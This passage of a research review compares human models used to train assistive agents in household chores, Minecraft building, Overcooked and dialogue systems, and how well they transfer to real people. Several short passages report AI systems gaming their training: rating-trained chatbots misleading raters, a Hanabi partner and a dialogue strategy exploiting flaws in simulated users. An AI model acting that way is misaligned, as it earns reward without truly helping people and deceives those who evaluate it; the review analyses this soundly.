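where p is the share of hypotheses in which the subgoal is useful. Suppose 12 hypotheses put a plate on the kitchen table and 8 put it on the coffee table. Bringing the plate saves the resident 20 steps and costs the helper 10. Putting it on the kitchen table scores 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2, but handing it to the resident is useful under every hypothesis and scores 10. So NOPA hands over the plate and leaves the choice of table to the resident. It also returns objects that turn out not to be needed.

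This way of helping gives some protection against a coverage failure, because a wrong guess about the table does no harm if the helper never acts on it. The protection lasts only while the 20 hypotheses differ about the table. If an unusual resident's behavior caused all 20 to include the same wrong table, NOPA would put the plate there.

### The same ten episodes with people

In simulation, NOPA sped up the chores more than any other helper that had to infer the goal. But it predicted the resident's actions with the same planner that controlled the resident, so its human model was about as good as it could be. The model and the resident first differed in the test with people.

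Ten participants who had never used the system controlled the resident in ten of the test episodes. They completed 40 trials, either alone or with one of three helpers. Puig and colleagues define the speed-up as the number of steps the resident takes alone, divided by the number taken with help, minus one. They chart the speed-ups for planner and human residents but don't give the values in the text. NOPA produced the largest speed-up with both kinds of resident, and its results with people did not differ significantly from its results with the planner on the same ten episodes (t(9) = 0.87, p = 0.40).

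The result is encouraging, but a test on ten pairs of results can reliably detect only a large difference. It has an 80% chance of detecting a gap about as big as the standard deviation of the paired differences, and it will often miss a smaller one. The p-value of 0.40 therefore does not show that the planner and the participants were equally easy to help.

The speed-up also measures goal inference only indirectly. A helper can save more time for people who wander about when working alone, which could hide a drop in how accurately it infers their goals. Puig and colleagues report that accuracy only for the simulated resident.

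There are still reasons to expect good transfer on these chores. Picking up a fork nearly reveals a person's goal, however clumsily they walked to the drawer. If a person's odd movements rule out every hypothesis, NOPA's network proposes new ones from what has changed in the apartment, without using the person's route. The chores also involve nothing like a key that works only once.

### MindZero

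The latest results on this benchmark come from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, who kept NOPA's way of choosing subgoals and replaced its goal inference with a small language model. The model reads a description of the apartment and the resident's actions, then lists possible goals mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ. Its training reward is

R = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

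For a given list of goals, R is highest when each qᵢ is proportional to P(actions | mᵢ) P(mᵢ), as Bayes' rule requires. If two goals are equally likely beforehand and would produce the actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, the best answer assigns them 75% and 25%.

The reward does not use the resident's true goal, so the system could be trained on unlabelled recordings of real residents. This removes one of the main reasons for training on simulated people. Zhang and colleagues did not try real recordings and trained on 20 episodes of the simulated resident. The method still needs P(actions | mᵢ), which a much larger language model supplies in the household experiments. That language model therefore serves as the human model, and if its predictions of how people behave are wrong, more recordings will not correct them.

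With simulated residents, the best version of MindZero gave a speed-up of 19.1%. The same small model without MindZero's training gave 2.3%, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini-3-Flash gave 17.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested twelve students, who each did four of the household tasks. MindZero sped them up by 19.7% on average, compared with 2.6% for the untrained small model, which slowed them down on two of the tasks. Gemini-3-Flash sped them up by 23.4%, which was not significantly different from MindZero's result.

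MindZero's speed-ups of 19.1% in simulation and 19.7% with people don't establish perfect transfer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the simulated one covers 16 episodes and the human one only four tasks. The speed-up with people also varied widely, from 7.6% on one task to 37.5% on another. The reported standard error of 6.3 points matches the spread between the four task averages, and with only four values it gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 40%.

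## A Minecraft building assistant and eight models of its user

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant can help someone build a house in the video game Minecraft, a task with far more possible goals than the few hundred in NOPA. They made eight models of the human player, trained an assistant with each one, and tested every assistant with all eight. They then gave one of the assistants to real players.

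### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a user and an assistant, who act in the same world and share one reward. Only the user knows the goal that determines the reward. In the Minecraft version, the goal is a house, which the user sees as a transparent blueprint over the building site. The assistant sees the site and the user's actions there.

The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. On each turn a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every cell and block type, that makes over 20,000 possible actions, though most are out of reach at any moment. If θ is the blueprint and d(s, θ) is the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn site s into the house, the reward for changing the site from s to s′ is

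R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct placement or breakage scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked, and the test houses do not appear in training. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for the assistant to compare one by one.

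Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. An assistant trained on ratings can score higher by misleading the raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the actual house, so the assistant gains nothing by only seeming helpful and has an incentive to find out what the user wants. During training, however, a human model takes the user's place, and the assistant learns to interpret that model's behaviour.

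### Predicting the house and the builder

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, hardly worked. The best of many tuned versions built 7% of the house. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it soon learns to place almost none.

The AssistanceZero method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network receives the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

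- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the user might take next
- the assistant actions that look most promising
- an estimate of the reward still to come

The assistant uses these outputs in a tree search. It simulates one of its own actions, samples a reply from the predicted user actions, and calculates the expected reward from the predicted house. For example, if stone belongs in an empty cell with probability p and the cell should otherwise stay empty, placing stone has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is 0.4 at p = 0.7 and −0.4 at p = 0.3. The assistant repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not considered before, where it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward. The network predicts the house again after each simulated user action, so the search can also find that it is better to wait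 for the user's next block.

The network learns to predict the house from games in which a simulated user builds from a known blueprint. As with other meta-learned goal inference, what it can infer depends on the goals and the human model used in training. The assistant's own actions are not evidence about the house, because it chose them without knowing the blueprint.

With a simulated user trained on human recordings, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the user's placements and breakages from 200 to 158. An assistant whose network had no memory of earlier turns built nothing useful. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the search helped by improving the network during training. These results don't guarantee that the assistant is the best possible partner, even for its own simulated user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026)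 describes provably optimal learning in such games as an open problem.

### Eight simulated builders

Two of the human models learned without human data, by building houses over and over for reward. One used PPO with a bonus for acting unpredictably, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero.

Three more were behaviour clones. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes by five people. In half the episodes the person played alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. One clone was trained on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on both. The clones have a memory of earlier turns, so a single clone can represent builders of different skill and adjust its predictions to how someone plays.

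The last three combined each clone with a search for actions that earn reward, a method called piKL.

The researchers used cross-entropy to measure how well each model predicts people. This is the average of −log P(action) over the actions people took, so lower is better. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its speed with that of real people.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | % built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
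|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Solo clone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13 | 30 | 58 |
| Assisted clone | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18 | 40 | 71 |
| Combined clone | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| Solo piKL | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40 | 66 | 82 |
| Assisted piKL | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42 | 74 | 92 |
| Combined piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | – | 42 | 80 | 95 |

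If the cross-entropy uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 1.89 means that the combined clone typically gave a person's action a probability of about 15%. AlphaZero's typical probability was about one in 940, and PPO's was one in 200,000. Spreading the probability evenly over all 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than a uniform guess because it put nearly all its probability on actions people did not take.

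Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. It is good evidence against the rational model, but weaker evidence against the Boltzmann-rational one, because they report only one setting of the bonus for unpredictability. That setting produced a builder who finished 96% of a house in five minutes, and a noisier builder would probably have predicted people better. Ghosal and colleagues advise fitting β to a few responses or erring towards a low value, which would apply here.

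### Why the clones are slow

The combined clone had the best cross-entropy of all eight models, yet after 20 minutes it had built less than people build in ten. Cross-entropy measures the clone's predictions on sites that people built, but when the clone builds alone, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Small errors then lead to larger ones because the 18 episodes contain few examples of how to recover.

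Cross-entropy can miss most of this. For example, a hypothetical clone matches a person perfectly, except that on 2% of turns it does something odd and then wanders for 50 turns because the site no longer resembles its training data. It works for an average of 50 turns between mistakes, so it builds at half the person's speed. Yet the same flaw raises its cross-entropy on recorded human play by only about 0.02.

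Programs trained to imitate game players have a similar weakness. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced piKL, discusses a chess program trained on about 10 million games by players rated 1900 to 1999. The program predicted these players' moves better than earlier programs did, but it played clearly worse than the players except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

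Their remedy is to search for good moves while staying close to the clone. In its simplest form, the rule is

P(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the clone's probability for action a, Q(a) is the action's estimated value and λ sets how closely to follow the clone. If the clone had no preferences, this would be the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ.

Suppose a builder has three options: placing the next block (worth 1), wandering off (worth 0), and a clever shortcut that people almost never use (worth 1.5). The clone assigns them probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. With λ = 0.5, piKL assigns 88%, 8% and 4%, while the Boltzmann rule with the same values assigns 26%, 4% and 71%. So piKL predicts much less wandering than the clone does, while still predicting that people will rarely take the shortcut.

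In chess, a moderate amount of search predicted people's moves slightly better than the clone alone, and the improvement was larger for stronger players. In Minecraft, search made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to that of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values for the search setting that controls this trade-off. After five minutes, the model had built 60% of the house with the setting at 10, 44% at 30, and 36% at 50. They chose 30 partly because 44% was close to the human figure of 42%. The speed of the piKL models was therefore fitted to people, so only the rest of their behaviour can count as a prediction.

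The piKL models also plan as if the other player will do nothing. This may be why search raised the combined model's cross-entropy by 0.21 on people who had an assistant, but by only 0.09 on people building alone. A person with a good helper may mark out a foundation and leave the digging to the helper, which would make no sense if the helper did nothing.

### Testing each assistant with the other users

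Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each human model and tested it on 100 episodes with each of the eight. This cross-evaluation covers every combination of training and test user, most of which were missing from the gridworld experiment of Shah and colleagues. The table averages the results over the three clones and, separately, over the three piKL models. "Actions" are the simulated user's placements and breakages, so fewer is better as long as the house gets built.

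| Assistant trained with | Actions, clone users | % built, clone users | Actions, piKL users | % built, piKL users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 189 | 67 | 244 | 88 |
| PPO | 187 | 67 | 228 | 90 |
| AlphaZero | 183 | 66 | 214 | 86 |
| Solo clone | 166 | 74 | 207 | 88 |
| Assisted clone | 161 | 74 | 194 | 87 |
| Combined clone | 162 | 76 | 205 | 90 |
| Solo piKL | 173 | 75 | 185 | 90 |
| Assisted piKL | 159 | 75 | 180 | 90 |
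| Combined piKL | 162 | 76 | 182 | 90 |

The assistants trained with PPO and AlphaZero users failed to generalise. They gave the clones almost no help and saved the piKL users much less work than the other assistants did. An assistant trained only with near-perfect builders gets little practice interpreting a misplaced block or a pause.

Assistants trained with the combined clone and with combined piKL helped clone users equally well, but with piKL users, the clone-trained assistant saved 39 actions and the piKL-trained one saved 62. Laidlaw and colleagues do not explain this difference. One possible reason is that clones building alone leave about a third of the house unfinished, so an assistant trained with them gets less practice at the later stages. In that case, the simulation would miss some situations even if the clones chose each action as a human would.

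The gap of 23 actions is probably not due to chance in the test episodes. In the paper's larger tests, averages over 1,000 episodes have a margin of about 3 actions, which implies a margin of about 9 for 100 episodes and 5 for an average of three such results. The difference between the assistants trained with assisted and combined piKL is too small to interpret. The recordings with a helper also seem to have mattered, since both assistants trained on the solo recordings did worse than their assisted counterparts.

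The assistants failed differently with very capable users. The PPO user needed 389 actions alone, and every assistant increased that number, even the one trained with it. Assistants trained with clones raised it most, to between 507 and 537, while those trained with piKL raised it to between 429 and 450. The PPO user builds 79% of the house within three minutes, so an assistant has little time to learn anything useful, and the user has to undo the assistant's mistakes. An assistant trained on slow builders could create extra work for an expert player in the same way.

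All six data-based users come from the same 18 episodes. If none of the five people recorded had a habit, such as finishing the inside of a house before its walls, none of the clones could learn it from the recordings, and the matrix cannot show how an assistant would handle it. The test therefore checks thoroughly how an assistant handles differences in building speed and planning, but less thoroughly how it handles differences between people.

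### Sixteen real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with combined piKL for the test with people. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the combined-piKL user needed 245 actions alone and 179 with this assistant, which is 27% fewer.

The researchers compared it with an assistant trained by imitation, in a process modelled on the early stages of chatbot training. That assistant first learned to predict the combined clone's actions without seeing the blueprint, using 10,000 simulated episodes. It then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. The best of 540 combinations of training settings saved the simulated user only about four actions.

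Sixteen participants each received a different house and built it five times: once for practice, then once alone, once with each of the two AI assistants, and once with an expert human player. The researchers balanced the order of the last four rounds across participants, because people build faster once they know the house. They did not tell participants which assistant was which, and neither the AI assistants nor the human expert had seen the houses before.

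| Assistant | Average helpfulness from 1 to 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero with combined piKL | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed to place and break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a chart, which rules out an exact comparison with the simulated 27%, the most direct measure of the sim-to-real gap. The two AI assistants still ranked in the same order with the simulated user as with real participants, and the imitation-trained one was nearly useless in both cases.

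The project page of Laidlaw and colleagues shows some of what the assistant did. After a player outlined a foundation, it dug out the inside. It continued a roof that a player had started, leaving the player free to work elsewhere. When it built the walls one block too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the rest. Participants particularly liked this response to corrections.

Such corrections probably transfer well from simulated to real users. Someone who breaks a block the assistant has just placed almost certainly doesn't want it there, however short-sighted or clumsy they are. A correctly placed block also shows part of the house directly, much as picking up a fork nearly revealed the goal in the household chores.

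### What real players have not yet tested

No real people used the assistants trained with the other seven human models. The human study shows that combined piKL is good enough to train a useful assistant, but not that a clone or even the PPO model would have been worse, so the ranking of the eight models is based on simulated tests. Checking the ranking with real people would require giving the same participants several AssistanceZero assistants that differ only in the simulated user they trained with. Researchers have compared training simulators this way for dialogue systems, but apparently not for Minecraft. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an open-source demo for real players that follows the AssistanceZero setup and could make a larger study easier.

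The closest evidence comes from an earlier study of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give limited hints. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained one artificial partner with a plain clone of human players and another with piKL models of several skill levels. They had about 240,000 recorded games, compared with 18 episodes in Minecraft.

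With 56 players of mixed ability, the clone-trained partner averaged 16.7 points out of 25 and the piKL-trained one 17.2, a difference well within the margin of error. In repeated games with experts, they averaged 21.2 and 22.2 (p = 0.097) and had perfect games 23% and 32% of the time (p = 0.058). These results weakly favour piKL, especially for strong players, as the chess results would suggest. But the piKL-trained partner also stayed closer to human play during its training and searched for better moves during the game. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test these parts separately, so the difference may not come from the human model.

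Scores with simulated partners were much higher. The clone-trained partner averaged 23.2 points with its clone, over six more than with the mixed group of real players. Some of that gap reflects the ability of the people who took part, since a team that makes three wrong plays scores zero. Hu and colleagues also suspect that the partner had learned to exploit the clone's flaws. In training, the partner tries many unusual moves that no human player in the clone's data ever faced, and the clone has to respond to them. If a strange move happens to make the clone play better, the partner learns to repeat it, though it may only confuse a real player. A Minecraft assistant could learn similar tricks, because its actions also change what the simulated user does next.

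## Overcooked: does a more varied population of simulated partners help?

An AI that trains with one model of a human can learn to exploit that model's flaws, as Hu and colleagues suspected in Hanabi. Training it with many different partners might prevent this. Researchers have tested the idea mostly in Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs share a small kitchen. In the usual research version, the chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points.

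Overcooked mainly tests coordination, and reading intentions is only part of the task. Both players want to deliver as many soups as possible, so the AI does not have to infer its partner's final goal, but it does have to anticipate their next step, such as fetching an onion or a plate, and keep out of their way. A high score can mean that the AI predicts its partner well, or only that it can keep cooking whatever the partner does.

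### Training with copies or with a clone

The research version of the game comes from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They wanted to know whether self-play, in which an AI trains with copies of itself, would work as well for cooperation as it had for Go. An AI that expects perfect play benefits from a human's mistake in a competitive game, but in a cooperative game the mistake hurts both players. In their example, an AI chooses a move that will earn 8 points if its partner also chooses the best move, but the partner chooses a different one and the pair earns 1.

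Agents were trained separately for each of five kitchens. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a behaviour clone of human players. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for a soup from it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with a human partner until the human gave way. Agents trained together in a population had similar problems.

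Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned an agent's habits and adapted to them, which a clone can't do.

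The clone did not cover all kinds of player. Carroll and colleagues discarded recorded games in which a pair scored below roughly what one person could score alone, so the clone's training data lacked the weakest pairs. They also tested an agent that planned its moves using a model of its partner. The agent did well with an exact model of the simulated human, but got stuck in loops when it planned with a clone trained on the other half of the recordings.

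The researchers considered whether their main result came from more varied training rather than from the clone's resemblance to a person. A clone acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so an AI that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population had not solved the problem. But that was weak evidence, because agents that train together for a shared reward tend to end up playing alike.

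### Half-trained partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents instead of a clone. The method first trains 32 self-play agents separately, from different random starting weights, so that they settle on different habits. It saves three versions of each: one before any training, one when the agent reaches half its final score, and one at the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 versions, whose weights are frozen, so it has to adapt to them.

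A half-trained agent can stand in for a less skilled person because it has learned only some of what earns points. It might bring onions reliably but be slow to collect the soup. The untrained version acts almost at random, like someone who has no idea what to do. Saving these versions requires no extra training. But a half-trained agent only loosely resembles a human beginner. A beginner usually knows that the soup has to reach the counter and fumbles with the controls, while the agent may not yet have learned to pursue that goal.

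Including less trained versions of the partners made a large difference. When paired with a clone of human players, the full method delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 without those versions. Varying the partners' network designs instead raised the average from 4.7 to 7.0, but adding that variation to the full method brought no improvement. The comparison does not show whether the untrained or half-trained versions mattered more, because it removed both together.

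In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. People scored highest on average when paired with a Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < 0.001 against every other type), and they preferred it to all the others. Removing the less trained partners from the training population again lowered the score significantly. Strouse and colleagues show the human scores only in charts.

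This result does not show that artificial variety is generally better than human data. The clone in the comparison learned from about 6,000 recorded steps per kitchen, a third of what Carroll and colleagues used for each of their clones. The experiment also compared many artificial partners with only one imitation of a person. Several clones of different people might have done better, as Strouse and colleagues acknowledge.

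### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar partners

A new partner may act in a way the AI has never encountered, which is a gap in partner coverage. They may also leave the kitchen in a state the AI has never encountered, such as with plates on several counters, which is a gap in state coverage. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online and found that stray plates were enough to make them fail. Some agents stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put down an onion and picked it up again, although they could still have made soup.

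A toy game shows how a gap in state coverage can look like a failure to understand a partner. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even always reveals the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He and Alice don't need to agree on a code, but a Bob trained with one Alice fails with another because he has learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with every Alice.

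To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play, then paired them with one another and saved every tenth state from these mixed games. Each agent then continued training only with itself, but started its games from randomly chosen saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. The agents therefore practised in situations that other partners had helped create.

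The table gives average scores for the three kitchens in which ordinary self-play agents had trouble with each other.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with itself | Ordinary training, with another agent | Varied starting states, with itself | Varied starting states, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
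| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage explains most of the trouble. That is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where the gap between the two scores fell from 61 points to 8. The gap fell by a bit more than half in Counter Circuit and by about 40% in Coordination Ring, so something else also matters there. The experiment did not include any people, and the saved states came from games with the same partners that the agents later faced in the test. A designer preparing for real people does not have the states those people will create.

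Even so, the result weakens earlier claims about the value of varied partners. A half-trained partner plays in an unfamiliar way, but it also creates unfamiliar states by dropping things in odd places and blocking corridors. An erratic clone does too, which makes the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely much more plausible. A direct test would have people play with two agents, one trained with half-trained partners and one trained only with itself but started from the states those partners leave behind. If both did equally well, the partners' behaviour would have helped only by creating those states.

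State coverage is not enough when a partner knows something the AI doesn't. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one player can see which recipe to cook. In one of them, the other player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients their partner puts in the pot, which is a small goal-inference problem. Varied starting states raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 36 to 112, but agents playing with themselves scored 170. Fictitious Co-Play scored 1, but it used a fairly small population and did badly even with itself, so this may not be a fair test of the method. In most of the other new kitchens, neither method scored much above zero with unfamiliar partners.

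### Searching for difficult partners

Choosing partners at random wastes practice on those an agent already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, a method that searches for partners the agent handles badly. The researchers first train a generative model on 100,000 games between simulated players. The model can then turn any list of 16 numbers into a partner with its own style of play. A second program, the adversary, searches for lists that produce difficult partners, while the agent learns to cooperate with those partners.

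If the adversary simply looked for the lowest score, it would choose useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. It therefore maximises regret:

regret = (partner's score with a copy of itself) − (partner's score with the agent)

A partner that does nothing scores 0 both with a copy of itself and with the agent, so its regret is 0. A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 60 with the agent has a regret of 140. This second partner can cook, so the agent has something to learn from it. The adversary also cannot change the generative model, so it cannot invent partners that deliberately sabotage the game.

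Forty people each played six rounds with different agents. In a kitchen with two possible ingredients, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from two earlier methods, possibly because all three were close to the best achievable score. Chaudhary and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸¹, which 240 rounds could hardly produce unless the test treated parts of a round as separate data points. The 38% is therefore more informative than the significance level.

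### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Most of these agents train in the same kitchen where they later meet people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes CECP, which varies the kitchen too. Its partners learn by self-play across thousands of computer-generated kitchens. The final agent then trains with early, middle and late versions of six partners, again in varied kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

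Each of 73 participants played in one of two kitchens, for 200 steps with each of six agents. CECP had the highest average score in both kitchens, significantly above the other five agents, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. The paper gives these scores only in a chart.

Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each population act in the same situation, with 0 meaning that they all act alike. In the two kitchens that people played in, CECP's partners were the least varied of the four populations measured, scoring 0.245 and 0.334. CoMeDi, which rewards new partners for playing badly with existing ones, produced the most varied population, scoring 0.456 and 0.493. CECP still did better with people than CoMeDi did. Varied kitchens may explain this, but so may the prediction task, since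 removing it clearly lowered CECP's scores with other agents.

The number of training environments probably also matters. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that varies only the kitchen, with just five training environments. In Counter Circuit, it scored 52 with unfamiliar agents, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play. Their own method penalises partners for coming near certain states, so that they find other ways to do the job. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, and this method scored highest in all five kitchens. The researchers tuned it separately for each kitchen, which may have helped. Avoiding part of a kitchen changes both the partner's strategy and the situations that arise, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

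### Skill, strategy and situation

Varying partners' skill has the most direct support from tests with people, because Strouse and colleagues compared the same method with and without less trained partners. Varying the situations has the clearest explanation for why it helps, and strong results when agents play with other agents, but the methods tested with people also changed other things. I expect much of the benefit of unskilled partners to come from the situations they create.

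The evidence for variety of strategy is more mixed, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. Two chefs can take different routes, for example, and still both only carry onions. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) found that self-play and Fictitious Co-Play produced populations made up mostly of onion carriers. Agents trained with these populations never put an onion in a pot themselves when paired with unfamiliar partners, and they scored zero with their least compatible partner. In PopGen's own method, a language model describes distinct roles and writes a program for each. Its agents averaged 31 points with their least compatible partner, although the results varied greatly between runs. In a separate test, agents still failed completely with at least one partner unless they had trained with three or more distinct partners.

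Teiletche and colleagues tested PopGen only with scripted partners that had sharply different roles, which favours a method that generates such roles. They say a human study is still necessary. But their result suggests why a high diversity score may not help. A population can score high because its partners differ in many small movements, even if they all do the same job.

Strategy also matters more when the situation does not reveal what a partner will do. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simpler game, in which two players earn a reward only if they both go to the same place, out of two. An agent that had trained with itself on many maps coped well with new maps, but with a new partner on a new map it scored about half as much as CECP. An assistant that has to infer a hidden goal faces a problem more like this game than like the ordinary Overcooked kitchens. Practising in more situations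 would help it work in new ones, but it would still need experience of how different people pursue the same goal.

### Different from each other, or similar to people?

A diversity score compares simulated partners with one another, so it can be high even if none of them resembles a person. Suppose that at some point in a game, half of all people go up and half go left. A simulated population split evenly between going down and standing still would get the same diversity score as one split evenly between going up and going left, even though none of its members would move as people do. GOAT's search does not solve this problem, because its generative model learned only from simulated players. PopGen checks whether its roles are realistic, but it asks a language model to judge them instead of comparing them with recordings of people.

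There is some evidence that the simulated partners overlap with real players. Strouse and colleagues found that people stand still much of the time, which fully trained self-play agents seldom do but clones and less trained partners do. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from CECP's internal state whether CECP's partner was an early, middle or late version, then applied it to games with people. The people it classed as late versions reported the most experience with Overcooked. The match was loose, but it suggests that early and late versions differ in some of the same ways as human beginners and experts.

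CECP also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. This may be only because weaker players are harder to predict. But they may also make mistakes that half-trained networks don't. If so, the simulated population covers weaker players least well, even though they most need a capable partner.

People also change during a game. In the smallest kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always delivered soup by the same path, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to move aside. The partners in Fictitious Co-Play and CECP trained only with copies of themselves, so they never had to adjust to anyone else. An agent trained with them can learn to adapt to its partner, but it gets little practice with partners who are also adapting.

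## User simulators for training dialogue systems

Unlike the assistants described so far, a dialogue system can ask a person what they want, so it has some control over the evidence it gets. If someone wants a restaurant for Friday, the system can ask about the price, suggest a place and see whether the person objects, or guess. What the system can infer from a reply depends on how people with different goals tend to reply. Someone who accepts the first suggestion may like it or may be in a hurry.

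Researchers often train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning, which takes more conversations than they can arrange with real people. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) gives this as the reason for starting with simulated users and moving to real ones later. During the simulated stage, the simulator is the system's whole training environment. The state is the conversation so far, the system's action is its next message, and the simulated user's reply determines the next state. Recorded conversations cannot fully replace a simulator, because they contain replies only to the messages that an earlier system sent.

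### Goals on a stack

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulator that needs no recorded conversations. Its goal consists of constraints, such as a bar in the town centre that serves beer, and requests, such as the bar's name, address and phone number. The simulator keeps everything it still has to communicate on a stack, a list in which items join and leave at the top. The stack starts with one item for each constraint at the top, then one for each request, and a goodbye at the bottom.

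To produce a message, the simulator pops a few items off the top of the stack and puts them into words. When the system replies, the simulator pushes new items on. In the paper's example, the simulated user first asks for a bar serving beer. The system misunderstands, offers a wine bar and asks about the price. The simulator pushes a new constraint, "cheap", onto the stack, then a correction on top of it. It pops only the correction, so in the next message the user insists on beer and ignores the question about price. "Cheap" stays on the stack until the following turn.

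The human model consists of the probabilities for how many items to pop and what to push. Schatzmann and colleagues set these by hand and used the simulator to train a system that tracks the probability of each possible user goal. The system's performance levelled off after about 25,000 simulated dialogues, whereas a typical collection of recordings contains about 1,000.

Forty people then held 160 spoken dialogues with the trained system. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of them (91%), even though the speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%. So a handwritten human model can be good enough when a goal consists of a few standard details that the system can check by asking. The researchers did not train a second system with a different simulator, and they note that the learned strategy may not be the best. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* instead fits the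 probabilities to real dialogues.

### A strategy that worked with only one kind of user

Two years earlier, *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, examined how much the choice of simulator affects the learned strategy. At the time, researchers usually tested a strategy on the same simulated user they had used to train it.

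The task was to book a flight by finding out and confirming the departure and destination cities, the date and the time. The researchers fitted three user models to 697 recorded dialogues between 97 people and four handwritten booking systems. The bigram model chooses a reply based only on the system's last action. The Levin model adds some conventional structure, such as usually answering the question asked. The Pietquin model also has a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction. The researchers then used each model to train one strategy over 100,000 simulated dialogues.

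In testing, a strategy earned 25 points for each detail it obtained and 25 more for confirming it, and lost a point for every action. The bigram strategy averaged 129.9 with the bigram user but only 62.9 with the Pietquin user. The best handwritten system had averaged 108.2 in the recordings.

The strategy trained on the bigram user had learned to exploit a flaw in that user. It often repeated a detail back ("so, to London") without asking anything, and the bigram user replied often enough for this to work. The Pietquin user, like most people, rarely responded to a correct statement that wasn't a question, so the strategy spent many turns waiting for a reply.

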